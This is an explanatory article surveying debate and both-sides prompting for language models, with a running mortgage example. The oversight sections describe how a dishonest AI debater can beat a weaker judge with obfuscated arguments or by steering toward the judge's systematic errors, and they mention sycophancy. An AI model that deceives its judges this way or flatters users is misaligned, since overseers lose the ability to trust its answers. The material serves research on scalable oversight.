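# Using language models to argue both sides of a question: does it improve reasoning or only produce plausible rebuttals?

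## Ways to make a language model argue both sides

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models can argue fluently for almost any position, and researchers and ordinary users have tried to use this ability in several ways. They ask a model to argue for a claim and then against it, set copies of a model to debate one another, or ask a model to argue against their own opinion. Some hope to get better answers from the model. Others want help checking a model's answers when they lack the knowledge to judge them alone, or want to think a decision through before making it.

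Most of the research is on "debate", a term that covers several rather different procedures. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in which AI systems debate one another and found no widely accepted definition even for this kind of debate. Applying each procedure to the same ordinary question helps show how they differ.

A household wants to borrow $300,000 over 25 years to buy a home. The bank offers either a 5% rate fixed for the first five years or a variable rate that starts at 4.5% and moves with the market. The monthly payment starts at about $1,750 on the fixed loan and $1,670 on the variable one. If the variable rate rose to 7% after a year, the payment would increase to about $2,100, which is more than the $1,900 the household can afford. Which loan should it take?

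### Four arrangements

The simplest method is a both-sides prompt, in which the household asks one model to argue for and against the fixed rate, in a single reply or in successive ones. TechRadar's *Le hack ChatGPT que personne n’utilise* recommends successive replies. The user asks an ordinary question, reads the answer, and then types the French for "convince me otherwise". The article's examples are paying for a productivity app and changing careers. The user sets the sides, and can either weigh the two cases or ask the model for a verdict. Asking for a verdict succeeds if the model is right more often than when it answers straight away. If the household weighs the cases itself, the prompt succeeds when it brings up something important that the household would otherwise have missed.

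In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model (or several different models) answer the question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Each copy first answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response, and it can repeat this for any number of rounds. Suppose two copies recommend the variable loan, while the third recommends the fixed one because a payment of $2,100 would break the budget. Each then reads the other two answers and responds again. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), each copy is prompted to treat the others' opinions as "additional advice" rather than to try to win the argument. In the version described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a majority vote over the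 last round decides the final answer.

This method doesn't assign sides to the copies. Each copy starts from whatever answer it produced and may later drop it, and if all three agree at the outset, there is no opposition. Some designs force disagreement by giving the debaters opposing positions and adding a judge. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38% of the 151 designs they examined. In 82% of the designs, all the debaters in a given debate were the same model, a setup called self-debate. All of these designs succeed if they produce correct final answers more often.

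Judged debate goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, each trying to win, and a judge decides between them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems and set the incentives with a scoring rule. The judge first assigned a probability to each of two answers. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then everyone took turns until the judge chose to stop. A debater scored log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge scored log₂ of the final probability on the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge had prolonged the debate. If the judge stops at 80% for the correct answer, the debater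 arguing for it scores −0.32 and the other −2.32. The rule rewards debaters only for persuading the judge, who is rewarded for being right, reporting honest probabilities and keeping the debate short.

In a recent version without human debaters, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge was either a person without expertise in the subject or a less capable model. On the mortgage question, one copy would have to argue that the variable loan will cost less and the other that the fixed loan will, regardless of how the model would answer if asked directly.

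Experimenters usually assign each model a side, but some let a model choose. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), one model picks its side and its opponent argues the other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran both kinds of debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Assigning sides tests whether a judge can tell a good case from a bad one. Letting a model choose is closer to the situation people will face, in which an AI system argues for the answer it would have given anyway and is sometimes wrong. Either kind of debate succeeds if the judge picks the right answer more often.

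In the last arrangement, the user already has a view and asks the model to argue against it. The household tells the model that it is about to sign for the variable rate and asks to be talked out of it. The model argues only the opposing side, and the user makes the decision. Caddy (2026), in *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe*, tried this on firmly held beliefs; TechRadar's *Don’t ask ChatGPT 'What should I do?'* offers a prompt meant to help readers reach better decisions themselves. A change of mind is a poor measure of success here, because the model may talk a household out of a sound plan, and a household that rechecks its budget after a strong objection has gained something even if it keeps its sound plan.

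### Three outcomes

Arguing both sides might therefore improve any of three things: the accuracy of the model's own answer, how often a judge picks the right answer, or the quality of a person's decision. These are easy to confuse because each can be called "better reasoning".

They are easier to tell apart when the household's question has a right answer, such as which loan will cost less over the next five years. Experimenters use questions whose answers they already know, so they don't have to wait. If three copies of a model debate such questions and their final answers are right more often than a single copy's, that doesn't show whether debate would help a judge. In a judged debate with assigned sides, one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer, however much the model knows. A more capable model may argue better for both answers, so the judge benefits only if the case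 for the right answer improves more.

A debate can also help a judge pick the correct answer without changing the model, which would still answer the same question much as before. Training the model on the judge's verdicts could change its answers, but that is a further step with its own problems. Kenton and colleagues study whether debate lets a weaker judge supervise a stronger model, and they explicitly distinguish this from using debate to improve a model's own output.

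Neither sort of accuracy settles what the household should do. Suppose the variable loan has a 60% chance of turning out cheaper. A judge scored on which loan will cost less should then choose the variable loan. But the household cannot pay $2,100 a month, so if there is a serious chance of rates near 7%, it may well be wiser to pay a little more for the fixed loan. It might also borrow less or split the loan between the two rates, which neither debater had any reason to suggest. The household might also hear the right answer and ignore it. Its decision can also improve when the model's verdict is wrong, for instance if one of the arguments leads the household to check the charge for repaying early.

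### Chance, votes and fair comparisons

A model asked the mortgage question twice may recommend different loans because of sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how the model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion.

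Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation. They sampled 40 separate answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning, and took the most common final answer. This method is called majority vote, or self-consistency. If there are only two possible answers and each sampled answer is independently right with probability 0.6, a vote of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a vote of five with probability 0.683. If each answer is right with probability 0.4, a vote of three is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single answer, because all the wrong answers are the same and usually win the vote. Where many answers are possible, voting can produce the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the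 example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose errors are spread over many values.

Multi-agent debate also draws several answers from a model, and it usually ends in a vote. If it beats a single answer, the vote alone might account for the whole gain. A fair test therefore compares debate with a majority vote over at least as many independent answers. If three copies answer and then revise once, they produce six answers, so the comparison should be a vote over at least six independent ones. Wang and colleagues point out that majority vote only works when answers come from a fixed set. A program can count votes for "fixed" and "variable", for example, but it can't find a majority among six essays on mortgages.

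A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so an accuracy of 60% is only ten points better than guessing. A judge who knows the subject does better than that even without a debate, so experimenters have to measure the judge's unaided accuracy to tell how much the debate helped. Kenton and colleagues have the judge answer unaided as a separate condition, while Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

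Michael and colleagues instead kept their judges near 50% at the start by using hidden evidence, which is a text or fact that the debaters can see but the judge cannot. Their questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the screen marked as genuine quotations. In the mortgage case, this would be like giving the debaters the bank's full contract and letting the judge see only the clauses they chose to quote. Hidden evidence imitates the gap in knowledge between an expert and a supervisor, but the judge then receives facts as well as arguments, and might improve because of the quotations alone. Carro and colleagues give their debaters no such access and rely on the debater being more capable than the judge.

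Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The judge could question the adviser, who was allowed twice as much text as a debater so that the judge received the same amount per round as in a debate. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. If the adviser instead chose its own side and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80% without telling right answers from wrong ones, which is one reason to assign sides. Consultancy and debate differ mainly in whether an opponent replies, so a gap in judges' accuracy between them is some evidence that the opposition itself matters.

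Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy may be too easy a baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a trial of "double consultancy", in which two advisers defend their own answers and never see each other's work. This helps separate the benefit of hearing two advisers from the benefit of having them respond to each other.

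Consultancy is meant as a worst case of training models on human approval, which developers do routinely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Some of those signals come from people, for example through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, or from a second model that imitates human ratings. (When a model does the judging itself, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true.

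Rewarding a model for human approval can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. Researchers disagree about its source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces its growth to human preference data that favour agreement, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most of it is present before developers train on preferences. If the household's question reveals a preference for the variable loan, the answer may lean the same way. The household could ask for the opposing case to correct for this, but a model that tends to give people what they want will also supply a forceful objection when asked, whether or not the objection is any good.

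Some researchers think that a judge who knows less than either of two capable debaters can find the truth more reliably when the debaters try to expose each other's errors. Others think that a model answers more accurately after reading and criticising competing answers. Sceptics think that a model can produce a convincing rebuttal to anything, true or false, so making it argue both sides produces more arguments without bringing anyone closer to the truth. They disagree on four questions: whether debate works better than asking the model several times and taking a vote, whether judges decide better after hearing both sides, whether training models to debate makes them more truthful, and whether people make better decisions when an AI system argues with them.

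## The case that opposing arguments help a judge find the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. People can train a system to do something they can't do themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip, as long as they can recognise a good attempt. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the supervisor might be unable to tell whether it is real, so the criticism would need a critic too. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something the supervisor can judge.

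### The debate game

In the game they proposed, each debater states an answer, and then both make a series of short statements. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by covering for the other. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. The hope is that after enough training, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Users can then take the trained model's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

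The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If the claim is true, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, so training debaters to win will also train them to be honest. The researchers tried the game with human players on a website, where two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. For example, Alice might truthfully say that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, answers that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else that fits. Each debater could reveal one pixel to settle such a dispute. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, though they ran no formal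 experiment.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't go through other considerations, such as beaches and temperatures. If both debaters always make their strongest point, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score after another champion has tried to beat it. The comparison slightly overstates the case for debate because, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges, few problems are already two-player zero-sum games.

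### Checking 1,024 numbers by looking at one

Suppose a company made 1,024 payments. A debater says they total $512,300, but the true total is $512,000. The judge can look up any single payment but has no time to add them all. The opponent asks the debater for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. If the two figures don't add up to $512,300, the judge can see the error at once. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose the debater correctly gives $250,000 for the first half but gives $262,300 for the second, when the true figure is $262,000. The opponent then picks the second half and asks for the totals of its two halves.

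Each step halves the number of payments in dispute, so after ten steps only one remains. The debater has now claimed a false amount for that payment, so the judge looks it up and rules against the debater. Spreading the error over many payments doesn't help, because the opponent can still pick a wrong half at every step. If the original total had been right, an honest debater would have reported every half correctly, and the opponent could never have reached a false payment.

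The judge has done ten additions of two numbers and looked up one payment. To be sure of a lone adviser's total, the judge would have to do all 1,023 additions. If the adviser wrote out every running total and slipped in one false addition, ten random checks would find it only about 1% of the time. The advantage grows with the size of the problem, since a million payments would take only 20 steps. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number, with a judge who only has to add, subtract and test one number at the end.

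### What a limited judge can settle

To make the argument general, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that has limited time. Its running time may grow only as a fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. A lone adviser can extend this to the class NP, which contains the questions whose correct answers come with a proof that the judge has time to check. (*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes consultancy in the same terms.) If *q* is the question, *x* the adviser's proof and *H* the judge's verdict, the answer is yes when

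∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

that is, when there is some proof the judge would accept. An opponent makes the test stricter. The answer is now yes when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

so the first debater needs a case *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

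This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from it that a judge's own abilities need not limit what the judge can supervise.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a judge has to read. It defines a problem's "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that the judge must inspect to be certain of the right verdict. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads only that step's location, stated result and two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The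 paper also proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows at most logarithmically with the question's length.

They estimate that a judge has to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is closer to a minimum than a typical figure, since any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question needs about 20, and their bound for a calculation of a trillion steps is 43. Both numbers are tiny, but most of these bits only give the location of the disputed step, and a person judging an argument in ordinary language doesn't read it bit by bit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead counts how often a debate requires human judgement, which is closer to the measure that matters in practice.

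### The digit experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

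The honest side clearly had an advantage in this game, but the opposition may not have caused the judge's improvement. The unaided judge saw random pixels, while in the debates a player who knew the answer chose half of them. An honest adviser alone might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The programs also didn't learn to debate. They chose each move by trying thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself, which a debater facing a person could not do. Researchers have since run debates with people and language models as judges, and trained models to debate, but the objections to the theory came before that work.

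### Errors that nobody can find

The opponent in the payments example can work out which half is wrong, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails in realistic arguments. They had people debate physics questions before human judges and changed the rules as they discovered ways to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which would have no record of the later debate.

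They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of those two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number.

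Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To construct one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the procedure many times. This gives the debater plenty of false claims to build on, without having to know which ones are false.

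If the opponent in the payments example couldn't tell which half was wrong, it would have to guess at each of the ten steps. If only one payment were false, the opponent would reach it once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge would look up a correct payment and rule for the liar. The judge could instead side with any opponent who insists there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the two situations look almost the same to the judge.

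This weakens much of the case for debate based on the comparison with PSPACE, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who would always find the error. When that power is limited, Barnes and Christiano conclude, a judge can trust essentially only what the debaters themselves have enough computing power to verify. In complexity terms, debate drops from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random checks. A single adviser who gives the judge a written proof can already achieve that. Debate could still help a person rely on an argument that is too long for people to check but short enough for an AI system to check in full. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this covers enough important decisions, because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim that they could not break down, in a reasonable time, into steps a layperson can verify.

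### Two replies

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have offered two ways around the problem. The earlier one, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limits the computing time of the debaters as well as the judge. One debater writes out a complete computation in steps simple enough for the judge to check, and the other looks for a false step. Finding one takes no more work than redoing the computation, so a debater who can do the computation can also find the false step. Under these conditions, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it uses only the permitted time. Training a model to win debates against itself would then favour correct answers.

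This works only if a debater can write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. A model may reach its answer by a short computation that only another AI system could follow, while the version a person could follow is too long for the model to produce. The debaters would then have to split the question into smaller ones and explore only one path, as in the payments example. A dishonest debater could again hide an error where neither side can find it.

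*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this case by giving the opponent an easier task. One debater, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

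In an argument with 1,024 steps and one hidden error, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole argument then has only a 36% chance of being right, so the judge has no reason to accept its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to point to an estimate that is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the error is either. This ignorance makes a dishonest debater lose, although it protected one under the old rules.

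A dishonest estimator can try the same thing on a correct argument. It gives 99.9% to each of 1,024 true steps, and the prover can only object that the figure should be 100%, a difference too small for most judges to assess. The protocol therefore only guarantees that an honest prover can win if the argument is "stable", meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. This condition is demanding, because in the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, an error in any one of many places could make the whole argument fail, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual point to side with the honest debater.

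A prover can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority. If five pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces from that source doesn't help. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that a judge who examined the pieces one at a time would see the same 10% error rate in both cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that their protocol can't verify that evidence is independent. Shared errors seem especially likely when one model, or several similar ones, supplied all the evidence.

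### When the judge is wrong

Even a debate that finds the right step fails if the judge gets that step wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Voting helps more with random errors than with systematic ones because, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes, only random errors average out if one asks often enough.

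Systematic errors can do far more damage in a debate than their frequency suggests. Suppose the judge always misreads one of the 1,024 payments as $300 more than it is. This judge would be right 99.9% of the time in a test on randomly chosen payments. But a dishonest debater who knows about the misreading can overstate that payment by exactly $300. The honest opponent will then follow the error, step by step, to the only payment the judge gets wrong, and the dishonest debater will win every time. Similarly, in the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered with random pixels, while the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest one couldn't show that a stroke was missing.

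Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that whenever a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can exploit them by steering the argument towards points the judge is likely to get wrong. Winning this way instead of by being right is known as judge hacking. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help only if the jurors' errors are largely independent, and a shared bias can make a jury less accurate than a single juror.

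In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer the debate toward. Carro and colleagues, who cite this argument, acknowledge that their own experiment, which used fixed, assigned statements, measured only average performance. A high average score is weak evidence of how well a judge would do against a debater trained to find claims the judge gets wrong.

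### What a both-sides prompt leaves out

The theory therefore applies only when each debater gains only by beating the other and argues nearly as well as possible, and when the judge can check the last step of the argument. These conditions are mostly missing when a household asks a chatbot to argue for and against a fixed-rate mortgage.

One model writes both cases, and nothing in the conversation rewards it for defeating its own earlier argument, so it may produce two reasonable lists of points that don't address each other. In the 2018 game, a debater also chooses its own answer and has a reason to choose the true one, because it should be easier to defend. The household has asked for both cases, so the model loses nothing by arguing for the worse loan. Using the same model for both sides is consistent with the theory, since Irving and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep the debaters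 equally strong.

The exchange also usually ends after a reply or two, before anyone has broken a disputed claim down into something that can be checked. If two near-perfect debaters never mentioned the charge for repaying early, that would suggest the charge doesn't matter, but in a chat the model may simply have left it out.

The household can sometimes supply the last step itself. It can calculate what it would pay at a rate of 7% and look up the repayment charge in the contract. But the choice between the loans depends largely on how likely rates are to reach 7%, which the household can't settle by looking something up.

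## The case that debate improves a model's own answers

Debate might make a model more accurate even if nobody rewards the debaters for winning and no judge can check the last step. Proponents argue that finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. If copies of a model make different mistakes, each copy can check the others' work, find errors and correct its own answer.

Suppose a copy of a model is right 60% of the time when it works alone, and picks the right solution 80% of the time when it compares a right one with a wrong one. Two copies answering independently will both be right 36% of the time and both be wrong 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% of cases, only one will be right. If they compare solutions in those cases, accuracy rises to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 74.4%. Accuracy would stay at 60% if the comparison worked no better than a coin toss, or if the copies always made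 the same mistakes, because they would then never have a right solution to compare with a wrong one.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and assess one another's arguments. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) applies their theory to debates between models, on the view that reasoning becomes easier when it is a social task.

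### Copies that read each other's answers

Du and colleagues give the example of a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT correctly worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The second copy set up the problem wrongly, used trial and error and answered 225. After reading the first copy's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 only after another round.

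Their main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, and two rounds of debate. They compared debate with a single answer, with asking one copy to criticise and revise its own answer, and, where answers were easy to count, with a majority vote of three. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Single answer | Self-criticism | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
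| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

The maths tests had only 100 questions each, so the four-point lead over voting on school maths could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger lead on arithmetic, but the debate used at least six answers while the vote used three. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also lists several later evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat repeated sampling.

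Unlike a vote, debate can produce a correct answer that none of the debaters started with. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it did not account for downloading the whole file again. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes because it left out the time before the restart and also made a mistake about how much remained. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added the 40 minutes before the restart, the 20-minute wait and 100 minutes for the full file to get the correct answer, 160 minutes. Du and colleagues found many such cases but don't report how common they were.

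Du and colleagues also noticed that copies of a model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain. Each copy expressed high confidence when asked directly, but quickly changed its answer after reading the others. When all the copies agreed from the start, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change the answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the ease of persuading a model could therefore measure its actual confidence. This helps when the model is guessing at a fact, because the guesses vary, but not when it has learned a falsehood well, because every copy will repeat it. Even copies that disagreed at first sometimes settled on a wrong answer and stated it confidently.

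The gains also depend on the subject. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) includes a test of the same method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model released in 2024. Two rounds of debate raised its accuracy from 42% to 72% on arithmetic, but only from 55.6% to 57.6% on medical questions. This may be because one copy of the model can check another's arithmetic by redoing it, but can't check a medical fact without knowing it.

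### An opponent that has to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, they call this "degeneration of thought" and try to prevent it by having copies of a model debate. One copy answers the question, and a second is told to disagree and give its own reasons and answer. A third copy judges after each round whether the two have found the solution, and can end the debate if they have. After three rounds, it has to choose a final answer.

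One of their questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The correct answer is four, because the small circle turns three times to cover the larger circumference and once more by travelling around the large circle. When the model reflected on the obvious answer of three, it confirmed that it had understood the problem and used the right formula. In the debate, the opponent objected that this answer left out the extra turn.

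On 200 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time when it answered directly, 27.5% after reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37% after debate. GPT-4, a more capable model, scored 51% without debate. The researchers also tested translation of Chinese sentences that are easy to take too literally. GPT-3.5 translated a sentence about destroying an enemy division as "Eat up an enemy division", and reflection didn't change this, but debate changed the verb to "eliminate". On sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's work 3.14 out of 5 without debate and 3.78 with it, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4.

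These tests suit the method unusually well because the opponent has to disagree with whatever the first copy wrote, and Liang and colleagues chose questions on which the first instinct is usually wrong. In their translation debates, judges sided with the opponent more often than with the first copy. If the first answer were right 90% of the time, the opponent would be arguing against the right answer in most debates, and the judge would have to reject its argument each time.

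Liang and colleagues got better results from telling the debaters that they needn't fully agree than from telling them to disagree on every point. They suspect that constant disagreement makes the debaters try to win instead of looking for the answer. Too little disagreement also hurt. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the copies of the model gave way too easily, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

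### Arguing for every possible answer

A single model can also write all the arguments itself, as in a both-sides prompt. *Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) proposes a method in which the model writes an argument for and an argument against each possible answer, then picks the answer with the strongest case. On the mortgage question, it would write four arguments, two about the fixed loan and two about the variable one. In another version, the model considers what would have to be true for each answer to be right, and which of these assumptions is most plausible. For instance, the variable loan costs less only if rates don't rise too far too soon.

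The usual alternative is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy think this tends to produce the most intuitive answer, while arguing for every option can bring out a strong counterargument the model would otherwise have missed. They tested nine models on nine tasks. At least one of their method's two versions beat chain-of-thought prompting in 47 of the 81 combinations of model and task, and beat both chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering in 38. This is a modest success, because having two versions gave the method an extra chance to win.

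The average gain over chain-of-thought prompting was 3.2 points for the smallest models but less than one point for the two largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models can argue so convincingly for wrong answers that the arguments become harder to rank. If they are right, the method could become less useful as models improve.

The results also varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own answers on a test of truthfulness, it scored 92% by arguing for each option, up from 82% by reasoning step by step. On the multiple-choice version, arguing for each option lowered its score from 66% to 56%. The multiple-choice result is probably more reliable, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the written answers, including its own.

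Instead of asking the model to rank the arguments, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a formula. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and then scores each argument between 0 and 1 in a separate step. A rule called DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") combines the scores. If the claim starts at *v*, the support is *s* and the attack is *a*, its final score is

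*v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) when *s* is larger than *a*, and

*v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that the variable mortgage will cost less over five years. The claim starts at 0.5, the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the attacking one 0.6. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Anything above 0.5 counts as true, so the program accepts the claim. If the two arguments' scores were swapped, the claim would score 0.4 and the program would reject it. Arguments on the same side reinforce one another, so two supporting arguments scoring 0.5 and 0.6 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The model can also write arguments for and against each argument, and the program then uses these to adjust each argument's score before it scores the original claim.

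Freedman and colleagues found that the method was about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting when each claim started at the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be true. Starting every claim at 0.5 makes the verdict depend entirely on the arguments. In 21 of 22 comparisons with one argument on each side, this was less accurate than asking the model directly. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 83% when the claim started at its own estimate and 74% when it started at 0.5. The arguments therefore seem to have added little to the model's own estimates.

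The advantage of this method is that people can see how the program reached its verdict and challenge it. In one case, the program rejected a true claim because the model had given a fallacious argument against it a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. A user can also argue with a chatbot's ordinary answer, but has no guarantee that correcting one step will change the conclusion in the right direction.

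### Training a model on its own debates

A debate takes several times as much computing as a single answer. Some researchers therefore use debates to train a model, hoping it will then answer better on its own.

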